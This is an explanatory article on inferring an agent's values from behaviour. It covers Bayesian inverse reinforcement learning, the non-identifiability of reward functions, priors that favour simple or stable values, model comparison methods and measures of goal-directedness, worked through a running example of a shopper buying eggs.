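# Inferring an agent's values from behaviour with priors for simplicity and stability

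## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what an agent does to what it cares about. Economists do this with shopping records, psychologists with choices in experiments, and computer scientists with the recorded movements of drivers, pilots and software agents. Many different sets of values usually fit the same record, so a statistical model's estimate depends partly on assumptions the observer made beforehand. Common assumptions are that an agent has few values, that its values rarely change, and that the same values apply in many situations.

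A shopper buys free-range eggs every week for £3, although eggs from caged hens are on the same shelf for £2. She may do this because she cares about hens, which is the obvious explanation, because she thinks free-range eggs taste better, because she likes the neighbours to see them in her basket, or out of habit. More than one of these reasons may apply.

To say anything more exact, the observer needs a model. A *value* is how much an agent cares about an outcome or a feature of outcomes, and the model writes it as a number. Let the shopper's value for hen welfare be w, in pounds: the extra she would pay for it. A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, turns values into a score for each option. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common form, the weighted sum

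R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

where each φ measures how much of some feature an option has (welfare, taste, price) and each w is the agent's value for that feature. The *value structure* is the architecture behind the sum: which values appear in it, how they relate to one another, and which situations, times or people share them.

### From values to choices and back

People do not always take the option with the highest score, so the model also needs a *choice rule*, which turns scores into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax rule:

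P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) / sum of exp(β × R) over all the options

The number β sets how strongly the agent's choices depend on reward. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it picks the option with the highest reward almost every time.

Two accounts of the agent lead to this formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) derives it from an agent that always chooses its best option but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see. If those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead treats β as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Both accounts give the same probabilities for a single choice, but when the shopper takes the caged eggs one week,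 the choice reflects a hidden reason under the first account and a mistake under the second.

Bayes' rule runs the model in reverse:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability that the observer gives to a reward function before seeing any behaviour. P(behaviour | R) is the *likelihood*, which comes from the choice rule. Combining them gives the *posterior*, the observer's updated probability. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still combine a prior with a softmax likelihood in this way, and they focus mostly on making the calculation feasible on large problems.

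On the eggs it takes one line. Suppose the shopper either cares nothing for hens (w = 0) or would pay £2 extra for their welfare (w = 2), and set β = 1. Free-range eggs cost £1 more, so their advantage in reward is w − 1. The softmax rule gives a free-range purchase a probability of 27% if w = 0 and 73% if w = 2. An observer who starts with a 20% probability that she cares moves, after one purchase, to

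(0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 0.40

and after three purchases to 83%, and after five to 97%.

Another hypothesis is that she cares nothing for hens but would pay £2 for better taste, which she believes free-range eggs have. This also gives every free-range purchase a probability of 73%, so the observer's odds of welfare against taste stay at their prior value, however many of these purchases the observer sees.

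### Choices that unfold over time

Suppose the shopper drives past the supermarket to a farm shop. An observer who scored each action separately would conclude that she enjoys driving. To avoid this, models of sequential behaviour use a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states (such as where the agent is and what it has), a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a) scores each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

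The score that matters for choice is now the total that an action leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected best Q in the next state)

The drive has a high Q because it leads to the eggs, even though its own R is negative. Replacing R with Q in the softmax rule gives a likelihood for whole sequences of actions. Inferring R from such behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Why even a rational agent's values stay ambiguous

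Even unlimited data from an agent that never errs is not enough to determine its reward function. The simplest example, which Arora and Doshi credit to early work in the field, is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns the same reward under this function, so any behaviour is optimal for it.

Less degenerate cases are more troubling. Watch an agent walk from place A to place B and stay there. It may like B, with a reward of 1 for each step spent in B and 0 in A. Or it may dislike A and feel nothing about B, with −1 in A and 0 in B. The second reward function is the first with 1 taken off everywhere. Every plan loses the same amount, so no plan gains on any other, and the agent walks to B in both cases. (The trick fails if the agent can end the task early, because a constant reward per step then makes longer or shorter tasks more attractive.)

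The scale of rewards is also ambiguous, because multiplying every reward by ten does not change which option is best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. They find that an observer cannot detect rescaling in a perfect maximiser but can in a softmax agent whose β is known. Usually the observer does not know β, and doubling all rewards while halving β has no effect on behaviour. In the egg example, measuring values in pounds fixes the unit, but different values can still produce the same behaviour: a shopper with w = 2 and β = 1 and a more careless one with w = 3 and β = ½ both buy free-range 73% of the time. If the price gap rose to £2.50, their rates would differ, at 38% and 56%.

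A perfect maximiser's behaviour also doesn't reveal how bad its rejected options were, since making an option it never takes even worse wouldn't change what it does. Some noise is useful here because a softmax agent sometimes takes the second-best option, and how often it does so shows how close that option was to the best. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, as well as on infinite data.

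The hardest ambiguity to see comes from shifting reward between states. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected h in the next state) − h(s)

Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the −h of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. Computer scientists call this *potential shaping*. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 for each step in B, with γ = 0.9. If h is 10 in B and 0 in A, the new reward function gives 9 for moving from A to B, 0 for staying in B, and −9 for leaving. An agent with the original reward function enjoys being in B, while an agent with the new one likes arriving, is indifferent to staying, and hates leaving. The two act identically, whether they are softmax agents or perfect ones.

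With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The shortfall is one number per state, which is exactly the freedom in h. Econometricians often close the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, for example that doing nothing has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still yield the wrong rewards.

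The choice between equivalent reward functions matters when the surroundings change, although any of them will reproduce the behaviour in the same surroundings. If someone locks the door from A to B, an agent that enjoys being in B has nothing to gain from trying it, but an agent that earned 9 for the act of setting off would try it for ever. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions which match in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. These differences are also useful evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that watching the agent in sufficiently different environments can narrow the set of possible reward functions. With real people, it is also hard to tell values from mistakes, because the true link between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex, as Skalse and Abate (2024)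 note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Where the methods came from

When the economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938, he hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes), not to recover values. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who buys bundle x when she could have afforded y reveals that she prefers x. Samuelson's consistency test was that she should not elsewhere reveal the opposite. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed what condition a finite list of purchases must meet for some utility function to explain it, which is roughly that no chain of revealed preferences loops back on itself. This condition determines whether any utility function fits, but not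 which one. Our shopper, who buys the same eggs every week at the same prices, passes the test, but we still can't tell why she buys them.

Control engineers had encountered much the same problem by 1964, under the name of inverse optimal control. The starting points in computer science are a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). The second paper describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell called the size of this set "degeneracy" and dealt with it heuristically, by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

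Ramachandran and Amir inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. In their motivating example, an agent keeps returning to three of four states. A large reward in any one of the three would explain this routine, and they saw no good reason to report one explanation and drop the others. They also proved that when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. This distribution peaks sharply at zero, so the algorithm's heuristic implicitly favours reward functions in which most rewards are negligible.

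### What a prior can prefer

Once the prior is explicit, the observer can ask what it favours, such as having few values. Ramachandran and Amir suggest Laplace or Gaussian priors for problems where most states have almost no reward, but favouring small values is different from favouring few values. In the egg example, suppose one shopper puts £2 on welfare and another puts £1 on welfare and £1 on taste. A Laplace prior penalises the sum of the sizes, which is 2 for both shoppers, so it favours neither. A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of squares, which is 4 for the first shopper and 2 for the second, so it favours the shopper with two values. To favour fewer values directly, the observer can give each value some prior probability of being exactly zero. If welfare and taste each have an independent one in ten chance of being present, "welfare alone" starts with a probability of 0.09 and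 "welfare and taste" with 0.01.

A prior can also favour values that are *stable over time*. Ramachandran and Amir assume the extreme case, in which the agent follows one unchanging policy, so a single reward function must explain every observation. Suppose the shopper buys free-range eggs for ten weeks and caged eggs for the next ten. If w drops from 2 to 0 halfway through, each purchase has a probability of 73%. The best-fitting fixed value, w = 1, gives each purchase a probability of 50%. Over all twenty weeks, the purchases are about 2,000 times more likely if w changed in this way than if it stayed at 1. An observer who had given such a change a prior probability of one in a hundred would now believe it had happened, while one who had given it one in ten thousand would still think it less likely than a fixed value.

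A prior can also favour values that are *shared across situations*. In a test on simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of states differing in a single detail, such as whether a door is locked, because such states probably have similar rewards. The shopper's concern for hens might likewise extend to pigs, or to shampoo that wasn't tested on animals. If she pays extra for the shampoo too, one shared value for animal welfare explains both purchases, whereas the taste hypothesis requires a second value to explain the shampoo. The shampoo purchase is therefore evidence for welfare over taste, but only for an observer who already expects values to carry over from eggs to shampoo.

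The preferences for simplicity and stability can conflict. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer who wants one reward function to explain a whole record of behaviour has to search a large space of complicated candidates, but can use much simpler ones by first dividing the record into segments. The agent's inferred reward function then changes from one segment to the next.

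## How simple value models are weighed against fit

Adding a value to a model can never worsen its best fit, because the observer can give the new value zero weight. An observer who judged models by fit alone would keep adding values until every odd purchase had its own explanation. To prevent this, a method has to penalize extra values, and the size of the penalty largely determines how many values the observer finds.

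Logarithms make the cost easy to see, because they turn Bayes' rule into a sum:

log posterior = log-likelihood + log prior − a constant

The constant is the same for every hypothesis. If a more complex hypothesis has a tenth of a simpler one's prior probability, it must make the data more than ten times as likely to become the more probable of the two. This requires a gain of more than 2.3 in natural log-likelihood. The prior penalty applies only once, whereas the gain in fit usually grows with each observation, so the gain from adding a value that really does improve predictions will eventually outweigh the penalty. Bajgar and colleagues train their model on the same two quantities: how badly the inferred rewards fit the expert's actions, and how far the inferred distribution over rewards has moved from the prior.

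### Penalties on the size of values

A Gaussian prior centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, gives a value of size w a penalty of w²/(2σ²). A Laplace prior with scale b gives it a penalty of |w|/b. The width of the prior determines how heavily this penalty weighs against fit. Halving b doubles the Laplace penalty for a given w, and halving σ quadruples the Gaussian penalty.

The Gaussian prior penalises the first penny above zero almost not at all, so even weak evidence moves the estimate off zero. The Laplace prior penalises the first penny as much as any other, so the best estimate stays at exactly zero unless the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. If the estimate from the purchases alone is ŵ, with standard error s, the Laplace estimate is zero when ŵ is smaller than s²/b and ŵ − s²/b otherwise.

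Suppose the purchases point to £2 for welfare and £0.30 for taste, each with a standard error of £0.50, and the Laplace prior's scale b is also £0.50. The Laplace estimates are then £1.50 and zero, while a Gaussian prior with the same variance gives £1.33 and £0.20. The Laplace prior depends only on the total size of the values, so moving weight from taste to welfare leaves the prior probability unchanged, and slightly better evidence for welfare can be enough to move all the weight there.

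A zero in the best estimate only means that the posterior peaks there. It doesn't mean the observer believes the value is absent, because neither the Laplace prior nor the posterior gives any probability to a value of exactly zero.

Researchers disagree about whether to report the posterior's peak. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, because the posterior usually has several peaks and no single one is very representative. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), defend the peak with a small example. Five states are arranged in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action usually moves the agent right and the other sends it back to the left end, and the best policy is always to head right. The peak gave this policy, but the posterior mean gave rewards under which an agent at the left end should stay there,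 even though the prior was centred on the true rewards. The mean went wrong because it averaged in many reward functions that don't fit the behaviour.

Choi and Kim also tested how the choice of prior affects the result. They simulated experts on grids divided into regions, each with its own weight, and inferred the weights from ten short trajectories. On the smallest problem, with 36 regions, the inferred weights were 4.45 away from the true ones under a uniform prior and 0.83 away under a Gaussian prior. Yet the resulting policies were almost equally good, with losses of 0.13 and 0.16 relative to the expert, so good predictions of behaviour don't guarantee accurate values. With 1,024 regions, the Gaussian prior also gave clearly better policies (a loss of 0.87 against 2.17). However, the true weights had been drawn from that same Gaussian, an advantage that real observers lack.

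Methods with no stated prior often have an implicit one. Choi and Kim show that several earlier algorithms are equivalent to maximising a posterior. Maximum margin planning has an implicit Gaussian prior, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning has a uniform one.

### Priors on which values are present

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta prior for problems where a few goal states matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all. This prior has peaks at both the low and high ends of the possible rewards. A more direct approach is to assign a prior probability to a value being exactly zero. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces this approach to the physicist Harold Jeffreys, who put half the probability on zero and late in life considered the approach his most important contribution to statistics.

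With the earlier one in ten chance of being present, each added value divides a model's prior probability by nine, which a gain of 2.2 in log-likelihood would offset. The right penalty depends on how many candidates there are. Under that prior, the expected number of real values is one with ten candidates, but a thousand with 10,000. Mattei gives the example of a study with 10,000 genes, where it seems reasonable to give more prior weight to models that use only a moderate number of them.

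Jeffreys and his colleague Dorothy Wrinch used the name "simplicity postulate" for the general rule that simpler laws have greater prior probability. Mattei points out that Bayesian model comparison contains a second Occam's razor, which works even when the observer gives every model the same prior. It comes from the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the model's prior on its parameters. A flexible model can fit many different records, so it spreads its probability across them and leaves less for the one that occurred.

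### One value or three

A shopper picks the welfare product 8 times out of 10 at home, 7 out of 10 at work and 3 out of 10 when travelling. She may have one value for welfare in all three settings, a separate value in each, or one value at home and work and another when travelling.

Each value fixes a probability p of picking the welfare product. Let every p have a uniform prior between 0 and 1. A particular sequence with k picks in n choices has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and averaging this over all values of p gives

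marginal likelihood = k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For home alone this is 8! × 2! / 11!, or 1 in 495. For work and travelling it is 1 in 1,320 each. Multiplying the three gives the probability of the data under the separate-values model, and putting k = 18 and n = 30 into the formula gives it under the one-value model.

| Model | Best-fit log-likelihood | Marginal likelihood | BIC (lower is better) | Leave-one-out score |
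|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared value | −20.19 | 1 in 2,681 million | 43.8 | −21.2 |
| Home and work share a value | −17.36 | 1 in 430 million | 41.5 | −19.3 |
| Three separate values | −17.22 | 1 in 862 million | 44.6 | −20.1 |

The model with three separate values necessarily fits best because it includes the simpler models as special cases. But the model in which home and work share a value has twice the marginal likelihood of the three-value model, because separating 8 out of 10 from 7 out of 10 raises the maximum log-likelihood by only 0.13. The single-value model does worst, because a shopper who picks the product 60% of the time everywhere would not often pick it only three times in ten while travelling.

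The two-group model has an unfair advantage if the observer noticed the pairing only after seeing the data. Grouping work with travelling gives a marginal likelihood of 1 in 1,921 million, and grouping home with travelling gives 1 in 4,656 million. If the observer must split the model's prior equally among all three possible pairings, its marginal likelihood is their average, 1 in 980 million, which is slightly lower than that of the model with three separate values. An observer who already had a reason to group home with work, perhaps because the agent shops in the same chain in both places, can use the higher figure for that pairing alone.

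A modest prior preference for a single value is enough to offset the evidence against it. An observer who initially favours it by 3.1 to 1 over three separate values ends up finding the two equally probable. Against the two-group model, the odds needed are 2.7 to 1, or 6.2 to 1 if the observer specified the home-and-work pairing in advance. After thirty purchases, an observer who started with a third of the probability on each kind of model (dividing the two-group share among the pairings) gives the single value 15%, while one who started with 80% on the single value and 10% on each of the others gives it 58%. More data would bring the two observers closer together. If the next thirty choices repeated the same pattern, the evidence would favour separate values over a single one by about 33 to 1, up from 3.1 to 1.

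Observers can also put a prior on the groupings. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that does this with a *Chinese restaurant process*. Each setting in turn joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group, so the observer doesn't have to fix the number of groups in advance. In its simplest form, where starting a new group is as likely as joining a group of one, the process gives a prior probability of one third to a single value, one sixth to each of the three pairings and one sixth to three separate values. After the thirty choices, the posterior probabilities are 47% for the home-and-work pairing, 23% for separate values and 15% for a single value.

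### Counting parameters and holding out data

For large models the average over the prior is hard to calculate, so statisticians often approximate it with the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC:

BIC = (number of values) × ln(number of choices) − 2 × (best-fit log-likelihood)

Under this rule, an extra value must raise the best-fit log-likelihood by at least half of ln n, which is 1.70 for thirty choices. Giving travelling its own value raises it by 2.84, so that addition is justified, but splitting home from work is not. The same penalty can be understood in terms of description length. With n choices, the data determine a probability only to within roughly 1/√n, so writing it down more precisely is wasteful, and writing it down to that precision takes about half of log₂ n bits.

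BIC ranks the single value slightly ahead of three separate ones, whereas the exact calculation favours separate values. BIC applies a penalty of ln 30 to every value, as if all thirty choices were informative about it, but only ten choices are informative about each separate value. Using ln 10 for the separate values gives odds of 3.4 to 1 in their favour, close to the exact 3.1 to 1. In small samples, the number of choices used in the penalty can change which model ranks first.

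In *cross-validation*, the observer hides some of the data, fits each model to the rest and scores it by the log-probability it gives to the hidden part. In the example, hiding each of the thirty choices in turn (leave-one-out) also ranks the home-and-work model first and the model with three separate values second. The method has no explicit penalty for complexity, but each additional value still lowers the score by about 1 compared with the best fit. This is smaller than BIC's penalty of 1.70 and, unlike BIC's, doesn't grow with the amount of data, so leave-one-out tends to accept more values than BIC does.

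Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the cross-validation scores for every possible size of hidden set, from a single observation up to the whole record. Leave-one-out cross-validation is one term in that sum, and it tests how well a model predicts one observation given all the others. The marginal likelihood also includes predictions made from very little data or from the prior alone. About 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

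### How a vague prior makes values expensive

This explains why a wider prior on w means that more evidence is needed before the marginal likelihood favours a model with more than one value. The effect is awkward because an observer with no strong opinion about how much the shopper might care for hens may choose a very wide prior to be fair.

Under the softmax rule from the egg example, with β = 1 and a price gap of £1, the uniform prior on choice probabilities is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior on w, centred on £1. This prior favours separate values over a single value by 3.1 to 1. If the observer instead spreads the prior on w evenly between −£10 and £10, the same thirty purchases favour the single value by 2.9 to 1. Between −£100 and £100, they favour it by about 290 to 1. The shopper and the best fits are the same in each case. The odds change because, over most of the wide range, she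 would pick the same product practically every time, so each new value puts most of its prior probability on behaviour that she doesn't show. Making the range ten times wider makes the penalty for each of the two extra values ten times larger.

Statisticians know this as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. According to Mattei, with a sufficiently diffuse prior on the parameters, the comparison selects the simplest model whatever the data are. Fong and Holmes demonstrate it with 100 points generated from a sloping line. When the prior variance on the slope was 1, the marginal likelihood was correctly higher for a line with a slope. When the variance was 10,000, it was higher for a flat line. They suggest training each model on part of the data, perhaps a tenth or a half, before scoring begins. In their test this picked the right model under every prior they tried, but the observer has to decide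 how much data to set aside.

### Predicting a setting nobody has seen

Suppose the shopper now buys food at an airport, for the first time in the observer's record. With one shared value, the probability that she picks the welfare product is (18 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 0.59. With separate values, the observer knows nothing about her value at the airport, so the probability is 0.5. Under the two-group model, the probability is 0.73 if the airport belongs with home and work, and 0.33 if it belongs with travelling.

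A model that accounts better for past behaviour can be less useful for predicting new behaviour. The model with three separate values accounts for the thirty purchases better than the single-value model, but it makes those purchases irrelevant to the airport. The observer can use both models through *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability. Mattei recommends this when no model truly stands out. If the observer considers only these two models and gives them equal priors, the single-value model has a posterior probability of 24% and the three-value model 76%, and the averaged prediction is 0.52.

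### The shortest description

Counting values is a crude measure of complexity. A reward function that gives 1 to every red square on a large grid has hundreds of non-zero rewards, but a short rule produces all of them. A prior based on *Kolmogorov complexity* instead gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the prior, so it is justified only if it at least doubles the probability of the data. Ten extra bits must raise that probability by a factor of at least 1,024.

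This prior penalises "reach the exit" about equally in a small maze and a huge one, given the map, but penalises an arbitrary table of rewards more as the maze grows, because the table gets longer with every square. No program can calculate K in general, and K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That difference stops mattering after enough data, but with thirty purchases it could easily determine which values are inferred.

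### Whether a system needs values in its description

All the models so far assume that the agent has some values, and only their number is in doubt. A simplicity prior can also test that assumption. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the physical stance, which predicts a system from its construction and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, which predicts it from beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For a strong go-playing program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of internal weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

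Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done so far to its next action. An *agent* is a utility function together with a policy that mostly maximises it. The observer averages over many possible devices to get one likelihood for the system's actions, averages over many possible agents to get another, and gives each side a prior of one half:

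P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

In the most general version, each device has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Orseau and colleagues use a standard bound to show that, over a record of any length, the weighted average over all devices loses at most ℓ bits compared with the device that best describes the system, where ℓ is that device's program length. A complicated device therefore needs a longer record before its better fit outweighs its lower prior weight.

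But this version has trouble telling agents from devices. A device program can contain an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than the length of the goal plus the fixed length of that interpreter. Orseau and colleagues consider a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. But their framework doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty for agents, with a prior of 2^−2ℓ for a utility function of length ℓ. This is a reasonable patch, but it shows that the observer chooses how to weigh agent descriptions against device descriptions, since the behaviour doesn't determine it.

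### What the gridworld trajectories showed

The experiments use a much simpler setting, a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to what is in the cell ahead of it and to its own last action, which makes 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. For each situation, the device model averages over all possible probabilities of the four moves, using a four-option version of the shopper formula. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon, and takes a best move towards it except for some fraction of errors. The agent model averages over that fraction too, and the result again contains the factor k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k is now the number of good moves. Neither model includes an explicit penalty for complexity, so any such penalty comes from the averaging.

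The table gives the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better.

| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to a balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have done, but it still favours an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and a purely reactive rule predicts the path even less well than an agent model does. When the system follows walls, a reactive rule predicts its movement far better than any of the four balloon goals does. Orseau and colleagues admit the temptation to say that this system "wants to avoid walls", but they did not include avoiding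 walls among the possible goals, so the comparison doesn't test that description.

When movement is random, the device gets a posterior probability of 92%, but a model that gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either hypothesis. Mattei warns that when none of the models is much use, a posterior close to one means only that the favoured model is less bad than the others.

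The agent model is also given a complete map and the solution to every route-planning problem without penalty, while the device model can see only one cell. This may be fair in a small grid, but the difference would matter more in a complicated environment. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

### Measuring goals without pricing them

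MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea of Dennett's but compare the agent with random guessing instead of with a device. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, finds the softmax agent with a given utility function that best predicts the system, then calculates how much better it predicts than random guessing. A mouse that can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling every reward doesn't change the score, because the method picks the best-fitting β each time. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

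When the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure uses the highest-scoring utility function in a permitted set. This risks overfitting, since any deterministic system perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend only on chosen outcomes, not on the actions themselves. They mention penalising complex utility functions as the alternative.

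Their experiment shows what happens without such a penalty. A simulated agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, which they enlarged from one square to four. As the region grew, the agent scored as less goal-directed when measured against the true goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the goal was treated as unknown, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did. A simplicity prior would help here only if "the nearest squares" took longer to describe than the whole region.

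*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that any deterministic pattern of behaviour can be given a made-to-measure goal which, combined with suitable beliefs about the world, makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The proof attributes to the system the belief that it will lose all chance of success if it ever departs from its actual behaviour. The paper presents this result as a challenge to anyone who hopes to detect agents from behaviour, and cites *Agents and Devices* as an example of such an attempt. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

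A description-length prior answers part of the challenge. The made-to-measure goal has to spell out everything the system does, so it is no shorter than a description of the behaviour and has no advantage over treating the system as a device. McGregor and colleagues themselves doubt that such a goal would often be a useful explanation, though their framework can't rank one attribution above another. The prior doesn't provide a sharp line between things with values and things without them. The answer is a matter of degree and depends on the observer's language and list of alternatives.

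Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be an objective measurement, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. They argue this partly because goals can be coarse or fine. A mouse running towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a single run fits all three. Orseau and colleagues would accept some of this, since they call their own result a subjective probability. But experiments can reduce the uncertainty about how finely to describe the goal. If the observer replaces the cheese with bread, only a mouse that wants to stop being hungry should still run towards it. Replacing it with a different piece of cheese would separate a mouse that wants the original piece from one that wants any cheese.

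More recent experiments with language models raise the same question of how many goals to attribute. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid. One version of the grid also contained a key, but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. An observer could call this one goal plus distraction, or two goals, one of them weak. Random errors are a poor explanation because they would not lead so reliably towards the key, but a second goal and a systematic mistake would produce the same moves. Arghal and colleagues also caution that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal, and they look for further evidence in the model's internal activity.

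### Paying for a change of goal

A system that changes its goal partway through can look as if it has no goal. In another trajectory from Orseau and colleagues, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one, so no single balloon explains the whole path. The path's negative log-likelihood is 92.1 under the hypothesis of an agent with a fixed goal and 64.5 under the hypothesis of a device. An observer who allowed only fixed goals would therefore favour the device by about a trillion to one.

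They then let the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so switches become less likely as the record grows. If the agent never switches, the penalty for allowing the possibility is at most ln(t + 1), which is 3.7 after 40 steps. Each actual switch adds a similar penalty plus ln 4 for the choice of a new goal, or about 5.1 at step 40. Allowing switches reduces the negative log-likelihood from 92.1 to 30.3, and the odds now favour an agent over a device by about 700 trillion to one. Using this model, an observer can't tell which balloon the system has turned towards until the system enters the middle corridor. From then on, the model assigns a high probability to green being the goal.

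## Assuming that values change rarely or slowly

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be starting her next errand. How an observer explains her turn depends on how readily they expect goals to change.

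The strictest assumption is that values never change. The prior then allows only histories in which w is the same every week, and the observer can adjust only β, which sets how careless the shopper may be. Suppose, as before, that she either would pay £2 for hen welfare or doesn't care about it, that β = 1, and that the observer starts with even odds. Each free-range purchase multiplies the odds that she cares by about 2.7, and each caged purchase divides them by the same factor. After ten free-range purchases, the odds are 22,000 to 1. If she then buys caged eggs, the observer treats this as a slip. She would have to buy them ten weeks in a row to bring the odds back to even.

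A *switching model* lets values jump. Before each purchase, the observer allows a probability c that her value has flipped since the last one:

P(cares this week) = (1 − c) × P(cared last week) + c × P(did not care last week)

The observer then updates this figure using Bayes' rule. With c = 5%, the observer's confidence that she cares never rises above about 97%, because there is always a chance that her values have just changed. The first caged purchase after a long free-range run lowers it to 82%, the second to 57% and the third to 32%. With c = 1%, it takes four caged purchases to fall below one half. With c = 50%, only the latest purchase counts. Instead of keeping c constant, Orseau and colleagues let it fall as the record grew longer.

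A *drift model* lets values move a little all the time. The usual prior is a Gaussian random walk:

w this week = w last week + a random step with standard deviation σ

With σ = £0.20, her value would typically change by about £1.44 over a year. The observer adjusts the estimate slightly after a surprising purchase, and further if similar purchases follow.

Drift priors penalise large steps, whereas switching priors penalise frequent changes. Under the random walk, a step of size d lowers the log prior by d²/(2σ²), so a £2 drop in a single week lowers it by 50, while the same drop in ten weekly steps of 20p lowers it by 5. Under a switching prior with c = 5%, each change lowers it by about 3 whatever its size, plus something for the choice of new value. The single drop therefore lowers it by about 3 and the ten small ones by about 30, before adding the amounts for the new values. As a result,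 an observer who assumes drift will tend to infer that a sudden change was spread over several weeks, and one who assumes switching will tend to infer a series of abrupt jumps from a gradual change.

### What people assume about a change of direction

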